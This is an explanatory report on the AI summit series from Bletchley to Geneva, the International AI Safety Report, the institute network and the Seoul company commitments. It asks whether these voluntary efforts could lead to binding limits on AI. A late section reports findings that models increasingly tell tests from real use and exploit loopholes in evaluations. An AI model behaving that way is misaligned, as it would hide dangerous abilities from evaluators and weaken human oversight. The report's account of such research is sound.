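# The International AI Safety Report, the safety institute network and the Seoul company commitments after the 2025 Paris summit

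## What did the Bletchley and Seoul summits set up, and what changed in Paris?

Since 2023, heads of government, ministers and company executives have met at a series of international summits on artificial intelligence. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and Britain jointly ran the second in May 2024, France and India jointly ran the third in February 2025, and India hosted the fourth in February 2026. Governments endorsed declarations that have no legal force and companies made voluntary promises, but none of the summits produced a treaty.

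Some of the work was meant to continue between summits, and the first two, at Bletchley and Seoul, produced three lasting results: a recurring scientific report on AI risk, a network of government institutes that test AI systems, and written safety promises by AI companies. By the third summit, held in Paris nine months after Seoul, the United States had a new administration, and the French hosts had shifted the programme from safety towards innovation and investment.

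### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain called the first summit to find next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Most of what followed depends on that term. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The governments also included narrower systems with comparably harmful capabilities. In practice, people use the term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Models that counted as frontier AI in 2023 are now far behind, and a promise about frontier AI applies to the models that have replaced them.

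Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the declaration, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. They agreed that substantial risks could arise if people misused the models on purpose, or if the makers lost control of them because the models' behaviour did not match what humans intended. The governments worried most about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They also saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional.

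The countries made modest promises in response. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each would make its own risk-based policies, which could differ. They would support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and meet again in 2024. They encouraged companies to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but did not oblige them to do anything. One passage of the declaration also favours "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, language that came to dominate later summits.

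On the second day, a smaller group met to discuss the testing of models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. China had endorsed the declaration the day before, but it is not on the list. The cooperation on testing that began here therefore involved fewer countries than the agreement on risk, and this was still the case in Seoul.

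Bletchley also produced the first of the three lasting outcomes. In a statement to the UK Parliament on the summit, ministers announced a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI. It became the International AI Safety Report, a recurring review of what researchers know about the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Governments and international organisations nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel that advises on the report.

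Around the same time, Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI), a public body that tests models and does safety research. Britain renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit was smaller and partly virtual. Leaders met by video on 21 May and ministers met in Seoul the next day, as the British government had announced in *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*. The official name, AI Seoul Summit, no longer contained the word "safety". Safety remained the first item of business, but the title of the leaders' text, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), also included innovation and inclusion.

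The ten countries that had joined the testing session at Bletchley signed that declaration, again with the European Union. A wider group of 27 countries and the European Union signed a separate ministerial statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Governments also agreed to work out, ideally before the French summit, at what point the risk from a frontier model would count as severe.

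The second lasting product, the network of safety institutes, began with an annex to the leaders' declaration, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Its signatories took the Bletchley testing session as one of their starting points. They wanted their institutes to work together. According to a UK government press release, this would involve sharing information about models, their limits and their risks, and monitoring specific harms and safety incidents where they occur. Ten governments' institutes launched the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a name it has since changed.

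The third product was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made in May 2024. Others joined later, bringing the total to 20. The main promise in these Seoul commitments is to publish a safety framework, in which a company explains which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk it would not accept, and what it does when a model comes near that level.

The three products fit together reasonably well on paper. Scientists would describe the risks, public institutes would measure them, and companies would say in advance how they would respond to the results. But nobody had the power under this arrangement to stop a company from releasing a model. Each part worked only as long as its participants remained willing, which is why a change of mood among governments, like the one visible in Paris, could matter so much.

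### Paris, February 2025

France and India chaired the third meeting, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025. Participants came from more than 100 countries. The agenda was much broader than before and included jobs, energy use, open models and access to AI in poorer countries.

Investment was a large part of the Paris summit. President Emmanuel Macron said private investors had pledged €109 billion to AI in France, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the European Union. The trade press treated these sums as one of the main results, as in eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*. Macron and von der Leyen also promised to cut red tape, according to Hallam's (2025) Deutsche Welle report, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. But Macron still defended regulation as necessary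 for public trust.

Safety remained on the agenda in Paris, but the word now mostly referred to issues other than catastrophic risk. A new coalition presented open-source tools for protecting children online, and an official side event dealt with "trustworthy innovation". New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit*, written by a participant, praised that event and the summit generally for giving countries outside the rich world a larger part in the debate. This was a gain over Bletchley in inclusion, but people who cared about catastrophic risks had reason to worry. *Leaked*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed such risks as "science fiction" shortly before the summit opened.

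The signatories of the Paris summit's declaration, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), set six priorities, from access to AI to its environmental footprint. They announced a platform for AI in the public interest and observatories to study AI's effects on energy and work. They also reaffirmed plans for a global dialogue and a scientific panel on AI at the United Nations. Only one paragraph is about safety. In it, governments commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments made there, and say they will keep working on transparency and on risks to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people read and see. There is nothing about biological or cyber weapons, loss of control, model testing, or the thresholds for severe risk that governments had promised in Seoul.

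Transformer had obtained a draft of 30 January and collected reactions to it. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, called it a wasted opportunity. Herbie Bradley, a former AISI employee, said it offered little but platitudes, with nothing concrete on research or government testing. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a policy organisation, was more positive about the energy observatory and the public interest platform, but asked for stronger action against large-scale risks. These reactions were to a draft, and Miotti's group campaigns on this subject, but they also apply to the final text because governments adopted the draft's paragraph on safety word for word.

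The speech people remember from Paris is by JD Vance, the American vice president. In *Remarks*, Vance (2025) said he had not come to talk about AI safety, and added, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." He said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and that other countries should buy it, and he argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and that the administration would make sure it created jobs. He attacked two European laws, the Digital Services Act on online content and the GDPR on privacy, and warned foreign governments against tightening the rules for American technology companies.

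Vance also said that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety", and many reports led with that line. But he conceded that safety concerns do not all "go out the window", a passage that the conservative Daily Signal quoted in *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025). He also asked for international regulatory regimes that would help the technology develop. In February 2025, the US government was hostile to Europe's rules and impatient with talk of risk, but it did not reject international rules as such until a year later.

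### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

Fifty-eight states, including China and India, signed the Paris declaration, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. Britain, which had started the summit series, did not sign it, and neither did the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies.

The US government never formally explained why it did not sign the declaration. The Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, noted that it declined to give reasons, and reporters used Vance's speech to explain the decision. That is reasonable, but the speech's four points describe the administration's AI policy in general, and none of them is about the declaration. Before the summit, Transformer had suggested more specifically that the Trump administration would find it hard to accept the draft's emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. The prediction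 turned out right, which gives this explanation some support, but it is not an official reason.

The British government explained why it did not sign. A spokesperson told the BBC that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity" in it on global governance and thought it avoided the harder questions about national security (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Downing Street added that the declaration did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, 2025). Five months later Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, gave almost the same explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords and said the government still intended to introduce AI legislation.

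The United States said it refused to sign because it feared too much regulation, while Britain said the declaration lacked substance. The text does not address national security, which supports the British complaint, but this is still an odd reason to refuse. Governments often sign thin declarations, and Britain signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was difficult to see what the government disagreed with.

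Many suspected that Britain was simply following the United States. Before the summit, Bradley had recommended that Britain strongly consider staying out if the United States did. But he no longer worked for the government, so his advice is not evidence of its motives. The government's official explanation has stayed consistent, and the suspicion has not been confirmed.

### Delhi, and Geneva next

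India's AI Impact Summit, from 16 to 21 February 2026, was the first in the series to be held in a developing country. More than 20 heads of state attended, along with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind. The stated goal was to move the conversation towards "demonstrable impact", according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IAPS.

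This time the United States and Britain signed. The declaration appeared late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than most people expected, with American and Chinese support, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). It had 88 endorsers then and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Russia also endorsed it.

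The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, contains no agreement on severe risks. Its full text does not use the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier", or name the earlier summits. The closest it comes is a short passage on "Secure and Trusted AI", in which governments recognise the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures and policies that enable innovation. They also welcome a voluntary online collection of tools and benchmarks.

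One sentence in that passage seems loosely based on the Bletchley text. In 2023 governments called a deeper understanding of potential *risks* "especially urgent", while in Delhi they wrote that a deeper understanding of potential *security aspects* "remains important".

The United States signed in the same week that it made its sharpest statement so far against international rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, led the delegation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI. He complained that focusing policy on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts out developing countries. He also criticized the United Nations dialogue on AI, which the Paris signatories had backed, for its "atmosphere of fear".

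The two are consistent given what the Delhi text leaves out. It drops the United Nations dialogue and panel, and it labels almost every initiative "voluntary". Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), written by participants, concludes that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal structures. That seems right, and it shows how much was given up for wide agreement, since the declaration with the most endorsers in the series also contains the least about severe risks.

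Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, after a series of preparatory events, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. The second priority brings back the word "safe", but applies it to the use of AI rather than to the building of frontier models. The Swiss have left room to change this framework.

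Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will shape the programme. The government expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and has ruled out letting sponsors influence the agenda, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

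| Summit | Date | Who endorsed the government text | Severe risks in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | Possible "catastrophic" harm from misuse or loss of control |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | Promise to define thresholds for severe risk |
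| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission; not the US or Britain | None; one paragraph on safety in general |
| AI Impact Summit, Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations, including the US, Britain and China | None |
| Geneva AI Summit | 21–22 June 2027 | Still to come | Still to come |

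## What is the claim that the summits made later limits on AI easier?

The channel claim is that a process without legal force can still preserve contacts, evidence and promises that governments could later use to set binding limits on AI. It is the best case for the summits, which did not limit AI themselves.

In its strongest form, the claim is about timing. Governments rarely legislate against a danger that seems remote. They act after an accident, a scandal or an election, and then they have only months. If there is already an agreed account of the danger, a public body able to test models, and a text setting out what developers ought to do, lawmakers can finish before attention moves elsewhere. On this view, the cold reception in Paris and the empty declaration in Delhi matter less than they seem to, provided that the three summit products still work when governments decide to act.

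A defender of this version can always reply that the moment for limits has not come yet. Checking the claim therefore means asking how the report, the institute network and the company commitments would each make limits easier.

### How voluntary products could lead to binding limits

The International AI Safety Report would make it easier for governments to agree that there is a problem. For example, two rival governments might discuss a joint limit on models that could help an amateur make a pathogen. If each had only its own experts, they would first argue over whether such models exist, and each would suspect the other of slanting the evidence for commercial reasons. If both had nominated advisers to the same scientific review, and the review described the capability, they could start by discussing what to do about it.

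The network of institutes would provide ongoing contacts that governments could use for new tasks. For example, engineers in two countries might test models together for two years and work out how to exchange sensitive results. If one country's parliament then required an outside body to examine every frontier model before release, it could give the job to an institute that already had the staff and methods, and the other country could accept the results instead of repeating the tests.

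The Seoul commitments would give legislators wording to copy. Suppose a bill requires every large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, and sets a fine for breaking it. A company that promised the same thing in Seoul can object to the fine, but it cannot easily call the duty unworkable. It may want the law, which would also bind competitors that promised nothing. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes a cycle in which companies find out how to meet a voluntary goal, the workable methods become best practice, and lawmakers codify them if too few companies follow. He adds that industry best practice can be the basis of a negligence lawsuit. Bello (2024), who led the Future of Life Institute's work on the Paris summit, urged the European Union to build the Seoul commitments into the code of practice under its AI Act.

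The idea predates its application to AI. Scholars of international law call non-binding agreements "soft law". *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) describes three pathways to deeper cooperation, taken from Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal: a framework treaty becomes more detailed, an agreement among a few states gains members, or a non-binding text leads to a binding one. The channel claim relies on the third pathway. Abbott and Snidal did not think soft law always leads to binding law, because states often prefer soft law for its own sake. It is easier to negotiate and requires them to give up less sovereignty.

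Shaffer and Pollack add that soft law tends to harden into binding law only where powerful states agree. Where they disagree, especially over who gains and who loses, some of them promote new texts to undermine the old ones. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but by February 2026 the United States rejected global governance of AI altogether. The Delhi declaration might be a case of new soft law displacing old, though it might equally be the most that 91 countries and organisations could accept. Shared evidence is of limited help in such conflicts, because two governments can agree on the evidence about pathogens and still disagree about whose companies should slow down.

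### The case for the summits

Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, published in autumn 2024, made an early and cautious version of the claim. The building block was a network of cooperating national institutes, with regular meetings to check progress and room for companies and other outsiders. The paper argued that such a loose arrangement could keep up with AI better than slower, more formal bodies. It called the institutes the most concrete result so far, but noted that they were not regulators and still needed to agree on risk thresholds and how to test.

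Brookings also compared the Seoul commitments with the promises the White House had earlier secured from American companies, which covered adversarial testing and the labelling of AI-generated content. The Seoul commitments were less specific, but they added a promise that companies would say at what point a severe risk becomes intolerable. The article called the process "somewhat fragile" and said that its success depended on keeping the focus on safety, which the Paris summit failed to do a few months later.

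A week before the Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo by 30 researchers (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), made a more confident case. It gave three reasons for the success of the first two summits. First, they dealt with the most capable systems, which no other forum did. Second, their regular dates served as deadlines, so companies promised in Seoul to present their frameworks in Paris. Third, attention from heads of government pushed companies to act and strengthened their safety teams. The memo also states that the European code of practice built on the summit commitments, which would be an example of the channel claim.

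Its central advice was to keep the governance of advanced AI as the core of the series. Six recommendations on organisation followed:

- Hold a summit every year, with a smaller technical and ministerial meeting in between.
- Keep a small core team from one summit to the next, short of a full permanent secretariat.
- Split participation into two tracks, one on advanced AI for the leading AI countries and companies, and one on public benefits for a much wider group.
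- Let countries bid to host, rotate between regions, and choose the host two years ahead.
- Have the past, present and next hosts plan the agenda together over several years.
- Work regularly with the United Nations and the network of institutes.

The proposed members of the advanced AI track included both the United States and China. Most of the plan aims to stop each new host from changing the summit's subject, as France was about to do. None of it would give the summits any power over companies, so even if governments had adopted it in full, legislators would still have had to pass any limits on them.

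Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Henry de Zoete, who led the British government's work on Bletchley and on setting up AISI, both helped write the memo, so they were judging their own work. They know from the inside how the summits influenced companies, but they also have a reason to rate the results highly. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a follow-up by Velasco, Schuler and colleagues published in July 2026, found that the series had grown but still relied on informal structures, an ad hoc secretariat and agendas set by the host. It again recommended two tracks.

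Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who shares their concern about severe risks, drew nearly the opposite lesson from Paris. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, he wrote that it would be a mistake to steer the Indian summit back towards Bletchley's goals. He argued that putting extreme risk, economic acceleration and social harms on one agenda would confuse separate issues, set their supporters against each other and produce watered-down texts. Severe risks needed "their own dedicated processes", close to technical and security experts. He thought this approach was also more likely to persuade Washington, because rules for a few advanced models would interfere less with the rest of the economy than broad regulation. Britain and the United States could start by testing models together, then bring in allies, perhaps through the network. Countries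 on good terms with both sides, such as Singapore, might help to connect China.

The Delhi declaration contained nothing on severe risks, but governments never tried the two-track design there, so the result is not evidence against that design. The two camps disagree about how much political attention is worth. Velasco and colleagues think that companies and ministries act because presidents are watching. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks that this attention no longer justifies the broad agenda that comes with it, which every host can reshape. If he is right, the channel claim could hold for the institutes and the report even though the summits themselves have stopped being useful.

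### Three less favourable readings

Perhaps the summits' products survived because they lost whatever might constrain anyone. Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, provides the most detailed material for this reading in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, a November 2025 article for the international law blog Opinio Juris. She credits Britain with starting the summits, the report and the institutes, then describes a "sharp turn" in 2025. Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration and renamed its institute. The United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both institutes, she argues, now deal only with security, meaning protection against outside threats and malicious actors, whereas safety had covered the full range of deliberate and accidental harms. The British institute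 also removed references to "societal impacts" from its public materials. Rachovitsa reported that the network had rejected an American and British proposal to change its name, but its members dropped the word "safety" from it in December.

Much of what Rachovitsa regrets losing concerns bias, fairness and harm to individuals, which matter but are not the severe risks that most worried governments at Bletchley. "Security" covers biological and cyber attacks, but as Rachovitsa defines it, it does not cover accidental loss of control, and dropping that risk would be the serious loss. Ó hÉigeartaigh saw a narrower focus on security as the best chance of keeping the work going. Whether the change looks like a retreat or a sensible narrowing therefore depends on which risks one has in mind.

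Britain's refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration can support both views. Rachovitsa saw it as a retreat from safety. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggested that it could instead show a willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy, since Britain had complained that the text was too weak.

On a harsher reading, the summits let governments put off binding law. A minister under pressure to regulate can point to the companies' promises or ongoing international talks and ask for patience. Critics of voluntary promises come close to this argument. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, asked governments to move from symbolic gestures to enforceable commitments. The Center for AI Safety, in AI Safety Newsletter's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, argued that companies can break their own safety policies without serious consequences and have a profit motive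 to do so. But promises can be insufficient without delaying law. Evidence of delay would be a government that was ready to legislate but held back because of the voluntary process. Britain decided to seek international agreement before a domestic AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026), which could be such a case or a sincere attempt at common rules.

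Finally, the summits may have been irrelevant to what followed. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) partly supports this, finding that each meeting moved things forward but that non-binding efforts "shrink in the face of accelerating technology and growing tensions". Brookings was hopeful, but still expected American politics to affect whether the voluntary promises became binding, citing a vetoed California bill and possible federal legislation. If state legislators were going to act anyway, the summits may have contributed nothing.

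### Four tests

The four readings make different predictions about any one of the summit products:

| Reading | Did it persist? | Did it keep a function that bears on severe risk? | Did anyone use it to impose a limit? | Did it make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel claim | Yes | Yes | Yes, when the chance came | Yes, limits came sooner or went further |
| Survived by giving things up | Yes | No | No | No |
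| Delayed binding law | Yes | Possibly | No, governments cited it as a reason to wait | Yes, limits came later |
| Irrelevant | Yes, because it cost little | Possibly | No, limits came from elsewhere | No |

Persistence is the easiest to observe. New editions of the report, continued meetings of the network and newly published safety frameworks count for the channel claim, and a product that stops counts against it. Evaluators call this a hoop test. As BetterEvaluation, a guide to evaluation methods, explains, an explanation that fails one is out, while one that passes has some support but no proof. (The commitments are a partial exception, since a legislator can copy a promise that companies have abandoned.)

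Passing proves little because survival was likely under all four readings, and evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. Suppose someone gives each reading a 25 per cent chance of being right, and thinks that under each of them a product had a 90 per cent chance of surviving until December 2026. After learning that it survived, she should still give each reading a 25 per cent chance.

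A better test is whether the report, the institutes and the company commitments still serve their original function. It counts for the claim if the report still assesses biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, if institutes still examine frontier models for them, and if companies' frameworks still name a level of risk they would not accept. It counts against the claim if the work has moved to harmless subjects, or if companies raise their thresholds whenever a model comes near them. A good record of compliance is not enough, because companies may have promised little more than they would have done anyway. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) warned that this is often why states comply with treaties. The best evidence therefore comes from promises that companies kept to their own disadvantage, such as by delaying a release.

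For the third test, a limit means a rule with legal consequences for developers who break it. The best evidence would be a law that copies the Seoul wording, an order that relies on the report's findings, or a statute that gives an institute the power to demand access to a model. A mention in a preamble would be weak evidence. Binding rules that make no use of the report, the institutes or the Seoul commitments would count against the claim, as would ministers who cite voluntary promises as a reason not to legislate. Brookings did not find the Seoul promise to define intolerable risk in the earlier White House commitments, so if that promise appears in a statute, Seoul is the more likely source.

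But Seoul is not the only possible source. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks, which inspired the Seoul commitments, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation. The last test is therefore to compare what happened with what would have happened without the summits, which nobody can observe directly. The claim would be stronger if companies that had no framework before Seoul published one by the Paris deadline, or if drafters said that they relied on the summit texts. It would be weaker if similar rules appeared just as early where the summits had no influence, or if an equally good model was available, such as Anthropic's policy, which legislators might have copied instead of the Seoul commitments.

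## Did the International AI Safety Report continue?

The International AI Safety Report continued after the Paris summit turned away from safety. A second full edition came out in February 2026, a year after the first, with the same chair and a greater focus on severe risks. But the United States no longer backs the report, and its chair also co-chairs a United Nations panel that has begun to cover some of the same topics.

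### Five publications in 21 months

Britain originally planned only one report. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set the rules for it, scheduled a first version for the second quarter of 2024 and a fuller one for the fourth. Officials were only to explore options for what came next, so all work on the report since Paris has required a new decision to continue.

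The interim version appeared in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit. Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key* reports that it had 96 expert authors and 298 pages.

A yearly report soon proved too slow, so Bengio and the second edition's lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, added shorter "Key Updates" between editions. They explained why in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. At the start of 2025, they wrote, the best models correctly answered about 5 per cent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across more than 100 fields. By October the figure was about 25 per cent. Between January and August, the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time grew from 40 minutes of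 human work to more than two hours. Models have since far exceeded all these figures.

The first update, on capabilities and what they mean for risk, is dated 15 October 2025 in the Australian government's *First key update* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025), published on 25 November, reviewed research on technical and other ways of managing the risks. The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the Delhi summit.

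That edition still appears to be the latest, and no Key Updates seem to have followed it. If the report stays annual, the next edition is due in early 2027, before the Geneva summit, so the lack of anything new by December 2026 does not mean that the series has ended. The gap is still long for a team that had called one report a year inadequate.

### How the writers produce an edition

The governments at Bletchley asked for the report, and Britain commissioned it and chose Yoshua Bengio to lead it. Under the 2024 rules, he decides the scope, appoints the writers and makes the final decisions on the text, including its wording. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the writing and review process. A team of more than 30 people writes the drafts, and outside specialists review the early ones. A combined draft then goes to the Expert Advisory Panel,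 a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept.

Under the rules, the panel meets at least twice for each edition, and Bengio and the secretariat try to bring its members to a consensus. If they fail, Bengio decides, and members who still object can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. A government therefore cannot block a finding. Governments have much more power over the reports of the UN's climate panel, whose summaries they approve line by line.

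The report depends heavily on the goodwill and budget of the British government. Britain shares the administrative work with Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. Nine members of the secretariat for the 2026 edition came from AISI and five from Mila. The British state also owns the copyright. In January 2025 the UK government promised to provide the secretariat until governments agreed on a "suitable long-term international home", and mentioned talks at the United Nations and in the network of institutes as places to discuss one. A year later governments had not agreed on a home, and the secretariat was still at AISI.

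According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), neither industry nor any government influenced the content of the first edition. Taken literally, that is hard to believe, because British officials administer the report. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the second edition, which assesses their products. But reviewers could only suggest changes, and the writers had full discretion.

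Bengio's authority is a more serious concern. He has firm views on the most disputed question, having warned for years that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and as chair he also decides the wording. The wide range of advisers limits his influence somewhat. They include the economist Daron Acemoglu, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

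The report recommends no policies, which probably helps to keep governments involved even though they disagree about regulation. The panel's members give only technical feedback, which doesn't commit their governments to anything. As a result, legislators can take facts from the report but would have to find wording for a law elsewhere, for example in the Seoul commitments.

### The United States drops out

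The United States and China both nominated members of the panel that advised on the report. The UK government's list of 4 July 2025, *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members*, names Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce, as the American nominee and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as the Chinese nominee. The list has places for 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Australia and the Philippines had not yet filled their places.

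The 2026 edition lists the same three organisations and 29 countries, including China. Only the United States is missing. Its absence is easy to overlook because the panel is officially described as "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is still true when the two are counted together. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) state the lower number of countries in a summary on Bengio's website.

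Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the new edition. He said American officials had commented on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. They gave no public reason, and the Commerce Department did not answer questions about it. The decision seems to have come late, since Bengio and colleagues still claimed the backing of 30 countries in October 2025.

American officials were more likely staying away from international bodies in general than objecting to something in the text. The United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, and Michael Kratsios, speaking in Delhi a few weeks after the report came out, rejected global governance of AI. This fits the timing, but it does not explain why American officials commented on drafts.

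The withdrawal of US support changed little in some respects. Researchers at American universities and think tanks still wrote large parts of the 2026 edition, and American companies still reviewed it. The report also carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government supporting it, so US support would not have implied agreement with its contents.

The report was supposed to spare rival governments from arguing over whether a danger exists. Losing the United States hurts that purpose most, because it and China are the two rivals that matter most, and now only China has a nominee. An American official who dislikes a finding can again dismiss it as other countries' science.

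### Why the second edition covers less

The first edition covered a wide range of harms, including bias, privacy, copyright and the environmental impact of AI. The second omits these four and concentrates on "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. In his foreword, Bengio gives two reasons for the change, which followed long consultations. Careful analysis is most valuable at the frontier, because uncertainty is greatest there. A narrower report would also complement other work, especially that of the new UN panel, instead of repeating it.

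The report still covers all the dangers that most worried governments at Bletchley, with separate sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. The chapter on risk management is about 50 pages long, nearly as long as the chapter on the risks themselves. The report also still covers some slower, more diffuse effects, such as effects on jobs and people's autonomy.

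This change is bad news for anyone who, like Mando Rachovitsa, regards bias and harm to individuals as central to AI safety. But it is the opposite of what one would expect if the report had survived by giving up its difficult subjects. The Trump administration dislikes the topics of bias and environmental impact, but there is no sign that the writers dropped them for that reason, and dropping them did not keep the United States' support.

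The narrower report also differed in focus from the summit where Britain planned to showcase it. In one of its forewords, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw praised thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, which are promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain capability. He also called the world's frameworks for managing risk "still immature". Later that month his government hosted the summit in Delhi. Officials there had the report's account of severe dangers but did not use it in their declaration, which does not contain the word "risk".

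Researchers have made more use of the report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with contributors from universities, AI companies and governments, bases its proposals partly on it. Bengio sits on the agenda's steering committee, so this is not fully independent evidence of the report's influence. It also doesn't show whether legislators have used the report.

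### What the 2026 edition found about companies' safeguards

In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, according to Bengio and colleagues. This count measures activity rather than safety, since a company can weaken its framework when updating it. The frameworks differ in which risks they cover. Most efforts to manage risk remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law.

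Some companies' actions when their models came close to a danger provide better evidence. Several released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The first Key Update had identified three such cases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 and its ChatGPT Agent, and Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Each company acted because it could not show that its model was safe, even though it had no proof of danger, which is roughly how a safety framework should work. But all three had frameworks before Seoul, so these cases are weak evidence of whether the summit changed anyone's behaviour.

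The report was less encouraging about testing, on which all such decisions rest. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that behaves better during tests could pass with a dangerous ability undetected. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) says that many safeguards have improved but calls current techniques "fallible". As a remedy, the report describes combining several imperfect measures, such as tests before release, monitoring afterwards and incident tracking, so that one may catch what another misses.

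All this creates what the International AI Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The report reduces the dilemma by collecting what researchers already know. But if models increasingly behave differently when tested, some of the evidence will become less reliable, which a literature review cannot fix.

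| | First full edition | Second full edition |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 29 January 2025 | 3 February 2026 |
| Presented at | Paris summit | Delhi summit |
| Countries behind it | 30, including the United States and China | 29, including China but not the United States |
| International bodies | UN, EU, OECD | UN, EU, OECD |
| Experts | About 100 (96 by one count) | More than 100 |
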